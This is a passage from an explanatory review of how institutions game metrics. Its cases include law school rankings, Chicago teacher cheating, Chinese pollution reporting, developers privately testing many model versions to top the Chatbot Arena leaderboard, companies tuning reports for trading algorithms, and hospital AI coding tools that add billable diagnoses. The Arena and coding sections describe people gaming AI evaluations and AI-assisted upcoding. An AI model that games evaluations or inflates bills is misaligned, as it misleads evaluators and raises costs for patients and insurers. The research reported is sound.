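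American law schools reorganized in response to a ranking by the magazine *U.S. News & World Report*. The ranking uses reputation surveys, new students' test scores and college grades, graduates' employment, spending per student and other measures. Espeland and Sauder interviewed deans, admissions officers and other staff about what the ranking had changed. Admissions offices gave more weight to the entrance test. Schools moved scholarship money from students who needed it to students with high scores, and spent heavily on brochures for the academics who filled in the reputation survey. Careers staff said that tracking down graduates for the employment figures took time they could have spent advising students.

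Some law schools improved the figures used in the *U.S. News* ranking by changing only who or what was counted. The ranking at first left out the test scores of part-time students, so schools could move applicants with low scores into part-time programmes or admit them as transfers in the second year. Some schools asked professors to take leave in the spring because the ranking counted teachers in the autumn. Schools could also raise their employment rate by counting graduates in any job. *U.S. News* later began to include part-time students and, with the American Bar Association, tightened the employment rules so that work in a beauty salon no longer counts the same as work in a law firm. Sauder said such changes don't seem to deter schools, which find new ways to raise the revised measures.

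Interviews can show how a ranking changes decisions, but not how many schools made each change or how it affected the education of lawyers. They also explain why schools would react to small changes in rank. *Do Rankings Matter?* (Sauder and Lancaster, 2006) studied the ranking's effect on admissions and found that it magnifies small, statistically random differences between schools. A chance drop in rank can therefore become self-fulfilling if it puts off strong applicants.

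Law schools eventually put pressure on the ranking itself. In November 2022 Yale and Harvard stopped supplying data to *U.S. News*, and other schools followed. One of their objections was that the ranking undervalued public-service jobs that schools fund for their graduates. *U.S. News* then gave these fellowships full weight and reduced the weight of the reputation surveys. A change that a graded party lobbies for can make a measure fairer and also benefit that party, as this one may have done for well-funded schools that can afford many fellowships.

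### Test scores in American schools

The strongest evidence for improvement in schools also comes from a test that carried no consequences. The No Child Left Behind Act of 2001 required American states to test pupils each year and to intervene in schools whose results did not improve enough. Some states already had such a system, so the law changed less for them. In *The Impact of No Child Left Behind on Student Achievement*, Thomas Dee and Brian Jacob (2011) compared those states with the rest, using a separate national test given to a sample of pupils. They estimated that by 2007 the law had raised fourth-graders' mathematics scores by 0.23 standard deviations, enough to move an average pupil to about the 59th percentile, but they found no improvement in reading. Test preparation is unlikely to explain the mathematics gain, because schools had little reason to prepare for the national test.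 The estimate does depend on the assumption that scores in the two groups of states would otherwise have followed similar trends.

Chicago's earlier reform had more mixed results. From 1996, the city put schools on probation if fewer than 15% of their pupils reached the national norm in reading on the Iowa Test of Basic Skills, and pupils in certain grades had to pass in reading and mathematics to move up. In *Accountability, Incentives and Behavior* (2005), Jacob found that scores on this test rose sharply relative to earlier trends and to other large Midwestern cities. Younger pupils did no better on a state test that carried no consequences for them, so their gains were specific to the Iowa test. Schools also placed more pupils in special education, where scores often did not count, and moved effort away from science and social studies, as the multitask model predicts.

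A few teachers changed the answers. Jacob and Levitt (2003), in *Rotten Apples*, searched for them in the answers that Chicago pupils had given to every question from 1993 to 2000. If a teacher has corrected the answer sheets, the class's scores should jump and then fall back the next year, because the pupils have not learned anything. Jacob and Levitt ranked every class's gain from 0 to 1 and calculated

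fluctuation = (rank of this year's gain)² + (1 − rank of next year's gain)²

A class that ranks at 0.95 one year and 0.10 the next scores 1.71. A good teacher's class might rank at 0.95 and then 0.50, which gives only 1.15.

Jacob and Levitt combined this with a search for unusual patterns of answers. For example, it is suspicious when fifteen weak pupils give the same correct answers to the last five questions, but not when ten bright pupils all get the first five right, since those questions are usually easy. In ordinary classes the two signs are almost unrelated, so classes with both stand out. They estimated that serious cheating took place in at least 4% to 5% of classrooms each year.

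In 2002 the city let them check the method. It retested more than 100 classrooms under close supervision a few weeks after the ordinary test. The table shows the average gain in reading since the previous spring, in points on the test's scale. The typical Chicago class gained 14.3 points.

| Classrooms | Gain on the ordinary test | Gain on the supervised retest |
|---|---|---|
| Suspicious answers, large gains | 28.8 | 12.6 |
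| Suspicious answers, no large gains | 16.6 | 7.8 |
| Normal answers, large gains | 20.6 | 21.1 |
| Chosen at random (reading and mathematics combined) | 14.5 | 12.2 |

Anyone judging by scores alone would have rated the teachers in the first and third groups excellent and missed the second group, in which cheating apparently made poor teaching look average. The city went on to investigate 29 cases, according to NBER's summary of the research, *Do Incentives Cause Teachers to Cheat?* (2003).

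The method still missed more than 40% of cases when Jacob and Levitt themselves altered six answers for half the pupils in a class. When they instead simulated a good teacher whose pupils made the same gains, it wrongly flagged the class only 2% of the time. Their estimate is therefore more likely to be too low than too high.

Cheating followed the incentives closely. After the 1996 reform it rose in low-achieving classes, which were the ones at risk, but not in classes with average or better results. For a class one standard deviation below average, probation raised the cheating rate by 0.43 percentage points and the promotion rule by about 0.65, on a base of 1.1% under the strictest definition. These effects are large given that the city did not close and restaff any elementary school under the policy during the period. Cheating also depended on opportunity. It was about 50% more likely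 when teachers supervised their own pupils' test, and 65% less likely in classes that combined grades, where a teacher would have had to alter two different test forms.

### Chinese cities before and after automatic monitors

In Chinese cities, the method of measurement changed while the stakes stayed the same, the reverse of what happened in Chicago. The central government judged local officials partly on air quality, but local staff collected and reported the readings. In 2012 it began installing automatic monitors that sent their data directly to Beijing, and different cities switched on different days. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Michael Greenstone, Guojun He, Ruixue Jia and Tong Liu, 2022) compared the readings just before each switch with those just after.

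Reported concentrations of PM10, particles small enough to inhale, rose by 35% as soon as monitors went live and stayed higher. Starting a monitor would not make the air dirtier, and honest errors in the old readings would have gone in both directions, so an average rise this large suggests that cities had been underreporting pollution. Online searches for face masks and air filters increased after the switch, which suggests that residents had bought too little protection while they relied on the old figures.

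This comparison measures falsification unusually well because researchers don't have to guess which cities were dishonest. It is weaker evidence about whether honest monitoring made the air cleaner. Officials who could no longer alter the numbers might have closed polluting factories or found ways to influence the air around the monitor, and a jump on a single day doesn't show which they did.

### AI developers on a public leaderboard

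AI developers, like the law schools, have recently been subject to an influential public ranking. Chatbot Arena, which began in 2023 and is now called Arena, ranks language models by popular vote. A visitor enters a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models and picks the better one. The site then converts the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model. Investors and journalists follow the ranking, so developers have much to gain from placing high.

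*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 developers. It found that the site had let a few large developers test many unreleased versions privately and publish only the one they preferred. Meta tested 27 in a single month before releasing its Llama 4 models. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, a smaller developer with models on the leaderboard. They began the study after noticing that the site showed visitors one of Cohere's models less often than the big companies' models. They disclose this interest, but it is still a reason to look closely at the parts that others dispute.

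The main dispute is over how much private testing helps. If the scores of a developer's versions vary with standard deviation σ, and follow a bell curve, then

expected advantage of the best over the average ≈ 1.9σ for 20 versions, or 2.0σ for 27

Singh and colleagues' simulation showed a gain of about 100 points from testing 20 versions, which implies that σ, the spread in the versions' scores, is a little over 50. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical reply, objects that this result depends entirely on the spread they assumed. Its own simulation, of 50 identical versions, found negligible differences and an effect a tenth as large as theirs. But the scores of identical versions differ only through luck in the voting, which shrinks as votes accumulate. Developers test versions that really differ, and if visitors prefer one version's style, it will keep its lead however many votes are added.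 The reply therefore estimates a limit on how much a developer can gain by luck, but doesn't show how much it can gain by finding out what visitors like.

Private testing also brings data. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data from Arena, while 83 models with openly available weights together received 30%. To test how much such data help, the researchers trained a model on different mixtures. Raising the share of Arena data from zero to 70% increased its win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a separate test built from the same kind of prompts. This shows that developers can learn to do well with Arena's visitors, but not whether their models became better or worse at anything else.

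Llama 4 was a clearer case of polish. The version Meta entered on the leaderboard was customized to appeal to human voters and differed from the one it released to the public. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, the leaderboard's operators said Meta should have made the customization clearer. They published more than 2,000 of the contests that voters had judged, added the public version to the leaderboard and said they would update their policies.

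The operators rejected much of *The Leaderboard Illusion*. According to the news site The Decoder, they said that they try to meet every developer's request for tests and that submitting several versions gives no automatic advantage. They also said that they publish a score only for the model a developer releases. Willison replied that this misses the point, because a developer that can test dozens of versions and quietly drop the rest has a strong incentive to build for the leaderboard.

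LMArena nevertheless promised some changes in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It would state openly that every developer may test several versions before release, and it would mark models that it had retired. If a developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel, the winner's score would be labeled "provisional" until it had collected 2,000 new votes after release. New votes correct for luck, but they come from the same kind of visitor, so they can't correct for a version built to please those visitors. Singh and colleagues had asked for more, including a ban on withdrawing scores and a strict limit on private versions, such as three at a time.

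Developers can also specialize without seeing the test questions, by training for the kinds of task that a leaderboard uses. *Strategic Evaluation* (Truong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes drawing the tasks at random so that specializing helps them less.

### The responses and how researchers found them

Most institutions in these cases responded in more than one way, and often improved while also gaming the score. The right-hand column of the table gives the evidence used to identify each response, and in most cases this evidence came from outside the score.

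| Response | Case | Sign by which it was found |
|---|---|---|
| Improve | New York hospitals named for high mortality | Adjusted mortality fell and stayed lower, with no fall in high-risk operations |
| Improve | American schools under No Child Left Behind | Mathematics scores rose on a separate test that carried no consequences |
| Polish | Meta's Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena | The version on the leaderboard was not the version released to the public |
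| Select who is counted | Bypass surgeons in New York and Pennsylvania | Bypass patients had needed less hospital care the year before, while heart attack patients had not |
| Select who is counted | British universities in 2014 | The number of staff submitted rose by almost half once universities lost most of their choice |
| Shift effort from the unmeasured | Chicago schools after 1996 | Smaller gains in science and social studies than in reading and mathematics |
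| Falsify | Chicago teachers | Odd patterns of answers, and gains that vanished on a supervised retest |
| Falsify | Chinese cities | Reported pollution jumped by 35% when automatic monitors took over |
| Build a permanent office | British universities and American law schools | Cost accounts, and interviews with staff about how they spent their time |
| Lobby over the measure | American law schools | Public refusals to supply data, followed by new weights in the ranking |
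| Lobby over the measure | Cohere and Chatbot Arena | The researchers' own account of their complaints to the operators |

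## Companies writing for machine readers, and hospitals billing against insurers' AI

American companies and hospitals were among the first organizations to write for software that acts on what it reads. Investment funds run company reports through programs that help decide which shares to trade, and health insurers use algorithms and AI to check hospitals' bills. Researchers can compare what thousands of companies and hospitals submitted over several years, but they know much less about how the software responded.

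### Which companies have machine readers

Listed companies in the United States file annual and quarterly reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock market regulator, which puts them online. An investment fund's program can download a report, measure its tone and place a trade within seconds. These trades can move the share price, so executives have reason to care how the program reads the report, even though it doesn't grade the company. Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening*, examined whether companies write differently when they expect programs to read their reports.

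Funds don't reveal which reports their programs analyse, so NBER's *Corporate Reporting in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) counts downloads. It treats an internet address as a machine if the address downloaded reports from more than 50 companies in one day, or if the SEC's logs identified it as a web crawler. Machine downloads grew from 360,861 in 2003 to about 165 million in 2016, or from 39% to 78% of the total. Among the downloaders the paper identifies, the heaviest were Renaissance Technologies and Two Sigma, two hedge funds that trade by algorithm.

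A program has to download a report to read it, but may download many that it never analyses, so the download count is an upper limit on machine readership. Cao and colleagues predicted each company's machine readership from its earlier downloads, so that an unusual report couldn't inflate the measure. As substitutes, they also tried the share of the company held by investment firms that had advertised AI jobs, and the supply of people with IT degrees in the states where its investors are headquartered.

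By all three measures, companies with more machine readers produced reports that software could process more easily, for instance because a program could separate the tables from the text. A one-standard-deviation rise in expected machine downloads was associated with a 0.24-standard-deviation rise in this "machine readability", while other downloads made no clear difference. Cleaner formatting is an improvement, and the first trades came sooner after reports with many machine readers, but slower investors may have lost out. The gap between buying and selling prices widened more right after these reports, which Cao and colleagues take as a sign that machines had gained an advantage from public information.

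### The words companies stopped using

A simple program measures a report's tone by counting negative words. Researchers and investors long relied on a general dictionary from Harvard to identify those words. In 2011 the finance researchers Tim Loughran and Bill McDonald published a word list designed for financial reports, and it became a leading source for trading programs.

The new list served as a natural experiment, because it changed how programs read certain words but not what the words mean to people. If companies write for machines, those with many machine readers should have begun to avoid the listed words, but not the words in the Harvard dictionary. In outline, the comparison is

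response to machines = (change in listed words − change in Harvard words) at companies with many machine readers − (the same difference) at companies with few

Across about 158,000 reports, companies with many machine readers cut their use of the listed words after 2011 but not their use of the Harvard words. Before 2011, companies with many machine readers and those with few had followed similar trends. The effect was small. A rise of one standard deviation in machine downloads was associated with a fall of 0.1 percentage points in the listed words' share of the text, or about 50 words in a 50,000-word report.

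After 2011, some words that matter to investors became less frequent: "correction" by 38%, "restatement" by 33%, "declined" by 21% and "misstatement" by 18%. In a restatement, a company admits that its earlier accounts were wrong. These falls alone are weak evidence, because companies probably had less bad news to report as the economy recovered from the financial crisis. The comparison with the Harvard words and with companies that had few machine readers removes much of that problem.

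Loughran and McDonald had also listed words that suggest lawsuits ("claimant"), uncertainty ("contingency"), and strong hesitation or certainty ("possibly", "always"). Heavy use of these words had predicted problems such as fraud and lawsuits. Companies with many machine readers cut back on all of them too.

The second natural experiment was the 2018 release of BERT, a Google language model that processes words in context. A word count can misclassify "The concern about a possible delay is unwarranted" as bad news, whereas BERT can classify the whole sentence. Avoiding listed words would therefore no longer be enough to avoid a negative rating. Using data from 2016 to 2019, Cao and colleagues found that companies whose investors were better equipped for AI reduced their share of negative sentences after BERT appeared. This evidence is weaker, because it comes from about 6,500 observations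 and the result for one of the two investor measures only just reached statistical significance.

Executives' voices may have changed as well. Since about 2008, some investors have used software to analyse emotion in earnings calls. The researchers ran an open-source program on 43,462 speeches from such calls between 2010 and 2016. Executives of companies with more machine readers sounded more positive, even after adjusting for how far earnings had differed from expectations. They also sounded slightly more excited, though not in every version of the analysis. The count of machine readers is based on downloads of written reports, which are a rough guide to who runs voice software. *How to Talk When a Machine is Listening*, the researchers' summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, gives only anecdotal evidence that executives hire voice coaches.

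Machine readers weren't assigned to companies at random, so the companies that attract them may differ in other ways, such as employing advisers who follow finance research. The effect was larger at companies that needed outside finance or faced little risk of lawsuits, which suggests that companies managed their tone deliberately. But the study's design can't show whether they concealed bad news or expressed it in other words. In one version of the analysis, their use of Harvard's negative words rose slightly, as it would if they had switched to synonyms. The study also doesn't show that any program was fooled. A fund could test this by checking whether the 2011 lists predict fraud and lawsuits as well at companies with many machine readers as at companies with few.

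Companies now also use AI to write. *More Than Human* used language models to detect AI-generated text in earnings calls from 2015 to 2024 and found it across many industries. The AI text was more positive and more sophisticated, but managers with stronger motives to distort the market's view relied on it less. When calls contained more AI text, analysts' forecasts had smaller errors and the gaps between buying and selling prices were narrower, especially when the chief executive's own style was unclear. Further tests suggest that the AI text caused these benefits. If so, AI writing has on average made companies easier to understand. The result depends on the detector, which might misclassify polished human speech as AI-generated.

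### How a diagnosis sets the price of a hospital stay

An insurer usually pays for a hospital stay according to its diagnosis-related group, a category based mainly on the patient's illness and treatment. The payment doesn't depend on what that stay cost. Many groups have more than one tier, and a secondary diagnosis can move a stay into a higher-paying one. A stroke patient who also has kidney disease can bring in more money than one who doesn't, because patients with both conditions usually need more care. The coded diagnoses are therefore a proxy for the care a patient needed. Doctor visits are paid on a similar scale of up to five levels, based on the difficulty of the medical decisions or the length of the visit.

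This gave hospitals a reason to record more diagnoses long before they had AI. *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability* (Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues, 2026) cites a study covering 2012 to 2016 in which hospitals coded more patients as severely ill, and were paid more, without evidence that the patients were sicker. Human coders did that work by searching charts. Now an AI scribe can listen to a doctor's conversation with a patient and write the notes, and a coding program can search notes and laboratory results for more diagnoses to bill. Of 43 non-profit hospital organizations that answered a survey in late 2024, 60% were testing or using scribes and 45% automatic coding.

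Insurers use AI before treatment to sort requests for prior authorization, which is the insurer's advance approval, and to help staff decide on them. After treatment, they use it to check claims. An insurer may then deny a claim or *downcode* it, which means paying it at a lower level than the hospital billed. Stanford HAI's *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance* cites a 2024 survey of large insurers in which 37% used AI for prior authorization and 44% for deciding claims. According to *Administrative AI* (2026), from the Peterson Health Technology Institute (PHTI), some insurers use algorithms to look for high-level codes that don't seem to fit the notes, or to compare a doctor's codes with those of colleagues who see similar patients.

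The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, a federation of insurers that cover one in three Americans, says that a clinician reviews every clinical denial by its members. The American Hospital Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Coding Intensity* (2026) objects that some insurers downcode claims automatically without reading the medical record. Both statements can be true if insurers don't count downcoding as a clinical denial.

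### Diagnoses without matching treatment

Blue Cross insurers pay the bills in question, so they gain if regulators or employers conclude that hospitals are overcharging. They also hold the claims data. Wennberg and colleagues, who wrote for the federation, analysed hospital stays from April 2022 to March 2025 and estimated

extra spending = cost of the 2024–25 mix of complex and simple stays − cost of the 2022–23 mix at the same prices

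This removes the effect of rising prices, but on its own it would also count patients who really were sicker. The researchers therefore looked for diagnoses that had become more common without a matching increase in treatment. Their main example is anaemia after heavy bleeding in childbirth, which doctors often treat with a blood transfusion. The table shows the share of maternity stays with this diagnosis and the share with a transfusion.

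| Hospitals | Anaemia code, spring 2022 | Anaemia code, early 2025 | Transfusion, spring 2022 | Transfusion, early 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anaemia codes grew by more than 30% | 4.0% | 12.3% | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| All others | 7.9% | 8.2% | 1.1% | 1.1% |

Transfusions in the first group rose by half, which Wennberg and colleagues describe as relatively flat, but anaemia codes rose far more. The number of transfusions per 100 anaemia codes fell from 20 in 2022 to 10 in 2025 in these hospitals, and from 14 to 13 in the others. The patients whom the first group had begun to code as anaemic were therefore much less likely to need blood than those it coded before. The first group started with half the anaemia coding rate of the others, so part of the rise could be overdue recording, but catching up can't explain why its rate finished 50% higher than theirs.

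One Blue Cross insurer went further and read the charts at a hospital system where coding of this anaemia had risen unusually fast, from 2.9% of maternity stays in 2022 to 23.5% in 2024. Fewer than 20% of the audited cases met clinical criteria for the diagnosis. The audit is more direct evidence of inflation than claims data, but it covered a single system that the insurer chose because it was an outlier, and the insurer's own specialist helped judge the cases.

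The federation's national figures are less certain. Wennberg and colleagues estimate that hospital costs per member rose by about 9% from 2023 to 2024, and that heavier coding without more care caused about a fifth of the increase. They estimate that the maternity anaemia codes cost $22 million over the period they studied, but the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association's *Study suggests AI is boosting hospital billing* gives the same sum for one year. It also says that AI coding tools may account for about $663 million in spending on hospital stays, and "more aggressive coding practices" for at least $1.67 billion in spending on outpatient care.

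A second analysis, in September 2026, put the added cost of more complex coding at $942 million between 2023 and 2025. *Blue Cross Blue Shield Group Says Hospital AI Coding Tools Helped Add* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that about 70% of this came from secondary diagnoses, many of which a program could find from a single laboratory value. Anaemia codes had again increased without a matching rise in transfusions, this time after procedures such as major bowel surgery. The federation's data chief, Luke Chalker, said that AI was one of several causes. Its head of clinical affairs, Razia Hashmi, said that some of the coding may be correct but that inflated coding was more likely (Muoio, 2026, *Hospitals' use of AI coding tools cost BCBSA plans $942M more*).

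AI's share of these sums is unknown. DHInsights' *Is AI-driven coding fueling a rise in healthcare costs?* (2026) points out that the first analysis doesn't identify which AI tools the hospitals used, if any. The federation relies on timing and on public announcements by hospitals and vendors. A hospital could also start recording this anaemia much more often without AI, by having its documentation specialists review births. RACmonitor's *Insight into a Payer's Perspective* notes that only some hospitals do this, and that those specialists often record the anaemia.

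The analytics company Trilliant Health, which advises hospitals, insurers and drugmakers, followed six large health systems from 2018 to 2024 in *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing*. It chose systems that had announced their use of AI scribes. The share of visits billed at the top two levels rose by about 12 to 20 percentage points for new patients, reaching 80% at one system, and by 7 to 12 points for returning patients.

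These increases can't measure the effect of scribes, because there was no comparison group and hospitals adopted most of the tools late in the period. New rules in 2021 also changed how doctors choose a level. Across all American doctors' offices, the share of returning-patient visits billed at the second-highest level had already risen from 38.5% in 2018 to 45.0% in 2023.

Trilliant Health concludes that the scribes probably led to fuller notes and that fraud is unlikely, since it would require a conspiracy among vendors or unrelated health systems. That argument is weak because hospitals all have the same financial reason to buy a tool that finds more to bill, so their codes could all become inflated without any coordination.

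### The hospitals' reply

The American Hospital Association, whose members' income depends on these codes, says hospital patients are sicker because the population is ageing, chronic disease is spreading and simpler cases now go to outpatient clinics. It cites a rise of about 5% between 2019 and 2024 in the case-mix index, a standard measure of how sick patients are. But hospitals' diagnosis codes feed into that index, so inflated coding would raise it too. Ageing is also a poor explanation for more anaemia among women giving birth, or for a jump at one hospital system that others in the same market didn't share.

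The hospitals have a stronger argument about treatment. Shawn Stack, an analyst at HFMA, an association of hospital finance staff, says in its *Payer study* (2026) that doctors manage many cases of anaemia after birth with iron, medication or observation. In Gale (2026), *AI Coding Dispute Intensifies as Payers Challenge Rising Hospital Charges*, the hospital executive Keisha Downes says that under the coding rules, hospitals should record a diagnosis if it led to evaluation, treatment or extra monitoring. The lack of a transfusion therefore doesn't make a code wrong, though it suggests a milder case, for which the higher payment may be too generous.

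The association also says hospitals have legal, ethical and contractual duties to code correctly, and that they audit their own work. Those duties forbid inventing a diagnosis, but a hospital can still add a true one that made little difference to the patient's care.

Its last argument is that insurers do the same thing when codes raise their own income. The government pays private insurers more for Medicare members with more diagnoses, and Congress's Medicare advisers linked such coding to $40 billion in overpayments in 2025. The health department's inspector general, HHS OIG, audited Blue Cross and Blue Shield of Alabama using 271 samples, each covering one member for one year. In 247 of them, medical records failed to support the diagnosis codes. The auditors had picked diagnoses at high risk of error, so this isn't the insurer's overall error rate. The insurers' record makes them less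 credible as neutral judges, but it doesn't make the hospitals' codes correct. If anything, it shows that insurers and hospitals both respond strongly to payment by diagnosis.

### What data would settle it

According to Bot Mutiny, Christopher Whaley, a health economist at Brown University, told CNBC that many of the added diagnoses are real ones that hospitals used to miss, while others don't affect the patient's care. Claims data can't distinguish these from false diagnoses, because a claim lists codes and procedures but not laboratory results or notes. Researchers faced a similar problem with New York's report cards for heart surgeons.

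To check anaemia coding, researchers would need blood test results and charts from before and after a hospital switched on its AI. Clinicians who didn't know the date or the bill could apply one definition of anaemia to a random sample of patients, including some without the code. If the newly coded patients met the definition as often as those coded earlier, and fewer true cases went uncoded, the hospital had been under-recording. If a smaller share met it, the codes had become inflated. The Blue Cross audit gives no result for the earlier period, so it can't show whether accuracy fell. Trilliant Health points out that scribes leave a digital record of each visit, which makes such audits easier.

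To attribute a change to AI, researchers would also need to know when each hospital adopted each tool, so that they could compare early and late adopters. *Association of Medicare Enrollment With Increased Inpatient Coding Intensity* (2026) offers another useful design. It compares the same people before and after they turn 65, when most Americans join Medicare, and finds heavier coding afterwards. Because the patients are the same, differences between the people on each kind of insurance can't explain the result, although the patients are older once they are on Medicare.

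### New departments, new vendors and who pays

The contest has changed how hospitals and insurers organize their work. Hospitals spent the past decade building programmes to improve clinical documentation, and many now buy AI to extend them. Some have also invested in the vendors. Wennberg and colleagues note that Cedars-Sinai invested in Fathom and Mass General Brigham joined a funding round for CodaMetrix, both of which are coding companies. Insurers have expanded their data analysis, automated claims review and chart audits. Stanford HAI found that most AI vendors in this market sell mainly to one side or the other.

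Hospitals have reasons other than billing to buy scribes. Trilliant Health cites a study of 263 clinicians in which the share with burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days. But the measured time savings can be small. PHTI puts them at about two hours per physician a year. PHTI also describes a health system where monthly revenue rose by $1,004 per clinician after a scribe arrived, mostly because more visits qualified for the top two billing levels. That figure comes from a study of customers of the scribe's vendor, Suki. *From burden to breakthrough*, published by Becker's Hospital Review, cites another health system's report that it gained $14,000 a year per clinician, more than enough to cover its investment. A hospital with gains like these can easily justify a permanent budget for the software.

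PHTI based much of its report on a January 2026 workshop with hospitals, insurers, vendors and officials, who spoke on condition of anonymity. Several described "bot wars", in which each side's software replies to the other's and the number of messages about a single request grows. Each round of prior authorization costs the insurer an estimated $40 to $50 and the hospital or doctor $20 to $30. If AI halved the cost of a round but doubled the number of rounds, it would save nothing, and both sides would still pay for the software. PHTI found no evidence yet that AI has lowered the average cost of a claim once the price of the tools is included. The workshop accounts are anecdotes from people with a stake in the issue, though they came from both sides.

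Hospitals that don't adopt AI can lose income when others do. Suppose two hospitals each treat 100 similar patients, and an insurer pays $10,000 for a complex stay and $8,000 for a simple one. Both code 40 stays as complex, so each receives $880,000. One then buys a coding tool and codes 60 stays as complex, which raises its income to $920,000, although care is unchanged at both hospitals. If the insurer cuts all its rates by 2.2%, its total spending returns to the old level, but the hospital with the tool receives about $900,000 and the other about $860,000. This gives the second hospital a strong reason to buy the tool too. If it does, and the insurer cuts rates again to offset the increase, both end up with their original income minus the cost of the software.

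This can happen even if every added diagnosis is true, because the insurer set its prices when hospitals recorded fewer diagnoses. According to PHTI, hospitals and practices without such tools tend to be smaller, rural and independent, and across-the-board cuts may hurt them most. If insurers don't recover the money, patients pay their share of a larger bill, and employers and members pay higher premiums.

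Hospitals and doctors have also lobbied against the insurers' response. Several insurers have paused, delayed or withdrawn downcoding policies after opposition from doctors and scrutiny by state regulators, and legislators in Missouri and Indiana introduced bills in 2026 to restrict downcoding by AI. In *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree*, LaPointe (2026) reports that vendors, who profit from the contest, blame the billing system. PHTI's participants generally favoured changing the prices of medical services. One option in PHTI's report is to adjust payment for high-level visits only at practices whose coding suddenly rises. This would spare practices that never bought the tools, but unless someone checked the charts, it would also penalize practices that had merely started recording illnesses they used to miss.

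## What people do when told that an AI will grade them

Companies and hospitals had years to learn how software reads their documents, and much else changed in that time, so it is hard to tell which changes in their behavior the software caused. An experiment can isolate the grader's effect by giving everyone the same task and changing only who they are told will grade it. Many job applicants are now told that AI will assess them, because laws such as the EU's AI Act and New York City's Local Law 144 require employers to disclose it.

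### Applicants who present themselves as analytical

*AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) reports 12 studies with 13,342 participants, mostly about applying for a job or a college place. In one, 513 people imagined applying to a fictitious college that would assess how they approached an unspecified task. Half read that an AI would assess them and half that a person would. On scales from 1 to 7, those who expected an AI rated their approach as more analytical (6.00 against 5.59) and less intuitive (4.20 against 4.82).

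Nothing depended on those answers, so a later study used a ranking to decide whether its 1,789 participants could join a research pool. They ranked eight attributes, four analytical and four intuitive, by how well each described them. The ranks of the four analytical attributes add up to between 10 (most analytical) and 26 (least analytical). The median total was 16 among people who expected an algorithm to assess them and 18 among those who expected a person to. The difference is small, equivalent to moving one analytical attribute above two intuitive ones.

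Goergen and colleagues attribute the shift to a *lay belief* (a common-sense idea about how something works, which may be wrong) that AI values analysis more than feeling or intuition. Participants rated the AI as more interested in analytical qualities than a human assessor would be, by 5.79 to 4.19, and those who held this belief more strongly also described themselves as more analytical.

Two further studies tried to change the belief. In the first, with 2,321 people, some of those facing an algorithm had to write down why their expectations about it might be wrong. Their median rank total was 20, the same as for people facing a human, compared with 18 for those who faced the algorithm without this exercise. In the second, after writing down why an algorithm might be able to focus on emotion and intuition, participants presented themselves as less analytical than people facing a human.

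These results are good evidence that the belief drives the behaviour, with two reservations. The second exercise came close to telling people which answer to give. In the first study, 196 people dropped out of the group that had to write, compared with 27 and 28 in the other groups, so those who stayed may have differed from the rest.

The result most relevant to employers comes from Goergen and colleagues, who questioned people twice, at least four days apart. Those who faced both kinds of assessor rated themselves 6.00 for analytical approach under AI and 5.52 under a human. The researchers calculated that 27% of participants would pass under AI assessment but not under human assessment if an employer accepted anyone who scored above 6.

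No AI selected anyone in this calculation, and the researchers chose the cut-off, although other cut-offs gave similar patterns. They also didn't subtract people who would pass only under a human assessor from the 27%, and some answers would cross the cut-off if people were asked again, whoever the assessor was. The calculation shows that the announcement could change who gets a job, but the 27% overstates the net effect.

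In the same study, people who described themselves with no assessor averaged 5.42, closer to the human group's first answers (5.60) than to the AI group's (5.85). People facing an AI also rated themselves lower on creativity, risk-taking, attention to ethical and social considerations, and effort.

### Captions written for ChatGPT or for a graduate

The captioning experiment by Almog and colleagues measured people's work rather than their self-descriptions. ChatGPT and graduate students both graded every caption. About half of the 208 workers knew that ChatGPT would grade them, and the other half knew that a graduate student would. Neither group knew about the other. Captions had to be 150 to 400 characters long and could earn up to 3 points each for being interesting, showing effort and being accurate.

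| Average per caption | Workers who expected ChatGPT | Workers who expected a graduate |
|---|---|---|
| Length in characters | 251 | 229 |
| Writing time in seconds | 85 | 94 |
| Captions with pasted text | 20.1% | 10.4% |
| Mark from ChatGPT, out of 9 | 6.05 | 6.32 |
| Mark from the graduate students, out of 9 | 5.07 | 4.97 |

The students and ChatGPT disagreed about which group did better, but both gave the captions written for ChatGPT lower marks than their length predicted. In the students' marks, 100 extra characters were worth about 1 point, so the 22 extra characters in these captions should have added about 0.22. The captions scored only 0.10 higher, a shortfall of 0.12. In ChatGPT's marks, 100 extra characters were worth 0.5 points, so the captions should have scored 0.11 higher. They scored 0.27 lower, a shortfall of 0.38. Across several ways of marking, Almog and colleagues estimate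 that quality at a given length was 12% to 21% of a standard deviation lower when workers expected ChatGPT to grade them.

Whether this counts as worse work depends on what the captions are for. The workers changed the length of their captions in response to AI grading, so holding length constant removes part of that response. An employer who wanted detail, and took the students' grades as the reference, would conclude that AI grading had slightly improved the captions, while one who wanted careful writing in a fixed space would conclude that it had made them worse.

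The payment method rules out one explanation for the lower quality, that workers relaxed because they expected ChatGPT to mark generously. Almog and colleagues paid $1 for each caption that a single evaluator ranked in the top 30% for its image, and a generous evaluator raises everyone's marks without changing the ranking. Expecting leniency would have been a reason to relax if the bonus had instead required a fixed mark, such as 7 points. Workers may still have tried less because they believed ChatGPT couldn't tell good captions from mediocre ones, or because they cared less about its opinion. When asked how happy a high mark made them, apart from the money, they averaged 4.09 out of 5 with ChatGPT and 4.41 with a human.

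Greater use of outside tools, such as ChatGPT itself, doesn't explain the drop either. Almog and colleagues treated pasted text as a sign of such help, and it was 9.7 percentage points more common when workers expected ChatGPT to grade them. But the students gave captions with pasted text higher marks, so more pasting should have raised the average for workers who expected ChatGPT. ChatGPT also preferred the captions written for a human, whether or not they contained pasted text. Pasting does explain the difference in writing time, since captions without it took nearly three times as long.

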